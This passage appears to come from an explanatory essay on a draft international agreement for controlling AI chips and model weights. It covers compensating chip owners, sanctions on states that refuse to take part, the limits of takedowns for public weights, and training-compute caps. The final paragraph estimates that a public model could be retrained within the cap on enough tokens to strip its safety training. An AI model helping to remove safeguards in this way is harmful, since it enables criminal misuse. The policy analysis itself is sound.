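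Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that many companies already rent computers in other people's buildings. They also suggest compensating owners, for example with cheap electricity, or buying the chips outright. At the same price per chip, the 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents that small installations may hold would cost roughly $30 billion to $60 billion. A group of large governments could afford that, but it is a lot to spend if the only aim is to prevent a few unauthorised copies.

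States that refuse to take part are a more serious problem. The draft would ban the sale of AI chips to them and allow sanctions, followed by stronger measures if they tried to build a superhuman AI. These measures could make large projects difficult, but a country that already has one suitable server can run a stolen model without buying anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They also write that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

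No rule can confine a model to known sites once its weights are public. RAND leaves such models out of its recommendations because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications and technology policy, says large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which could make takedown requests somewhat more effective. Such requests would help more against a public service than against a private copy.

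MIRI's draft would limit further training of public models, but not their use. Further training would need approval above 10²² calculations and be banned above 10²³. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so K3 could be trained on about 16 billion more tokens without approval. That is probably far more than someone would need to remove its safety training. The limit might stop a group from making K3 much stronger, but it would not stop a criminal from making it more likely to comply with harmful requests.
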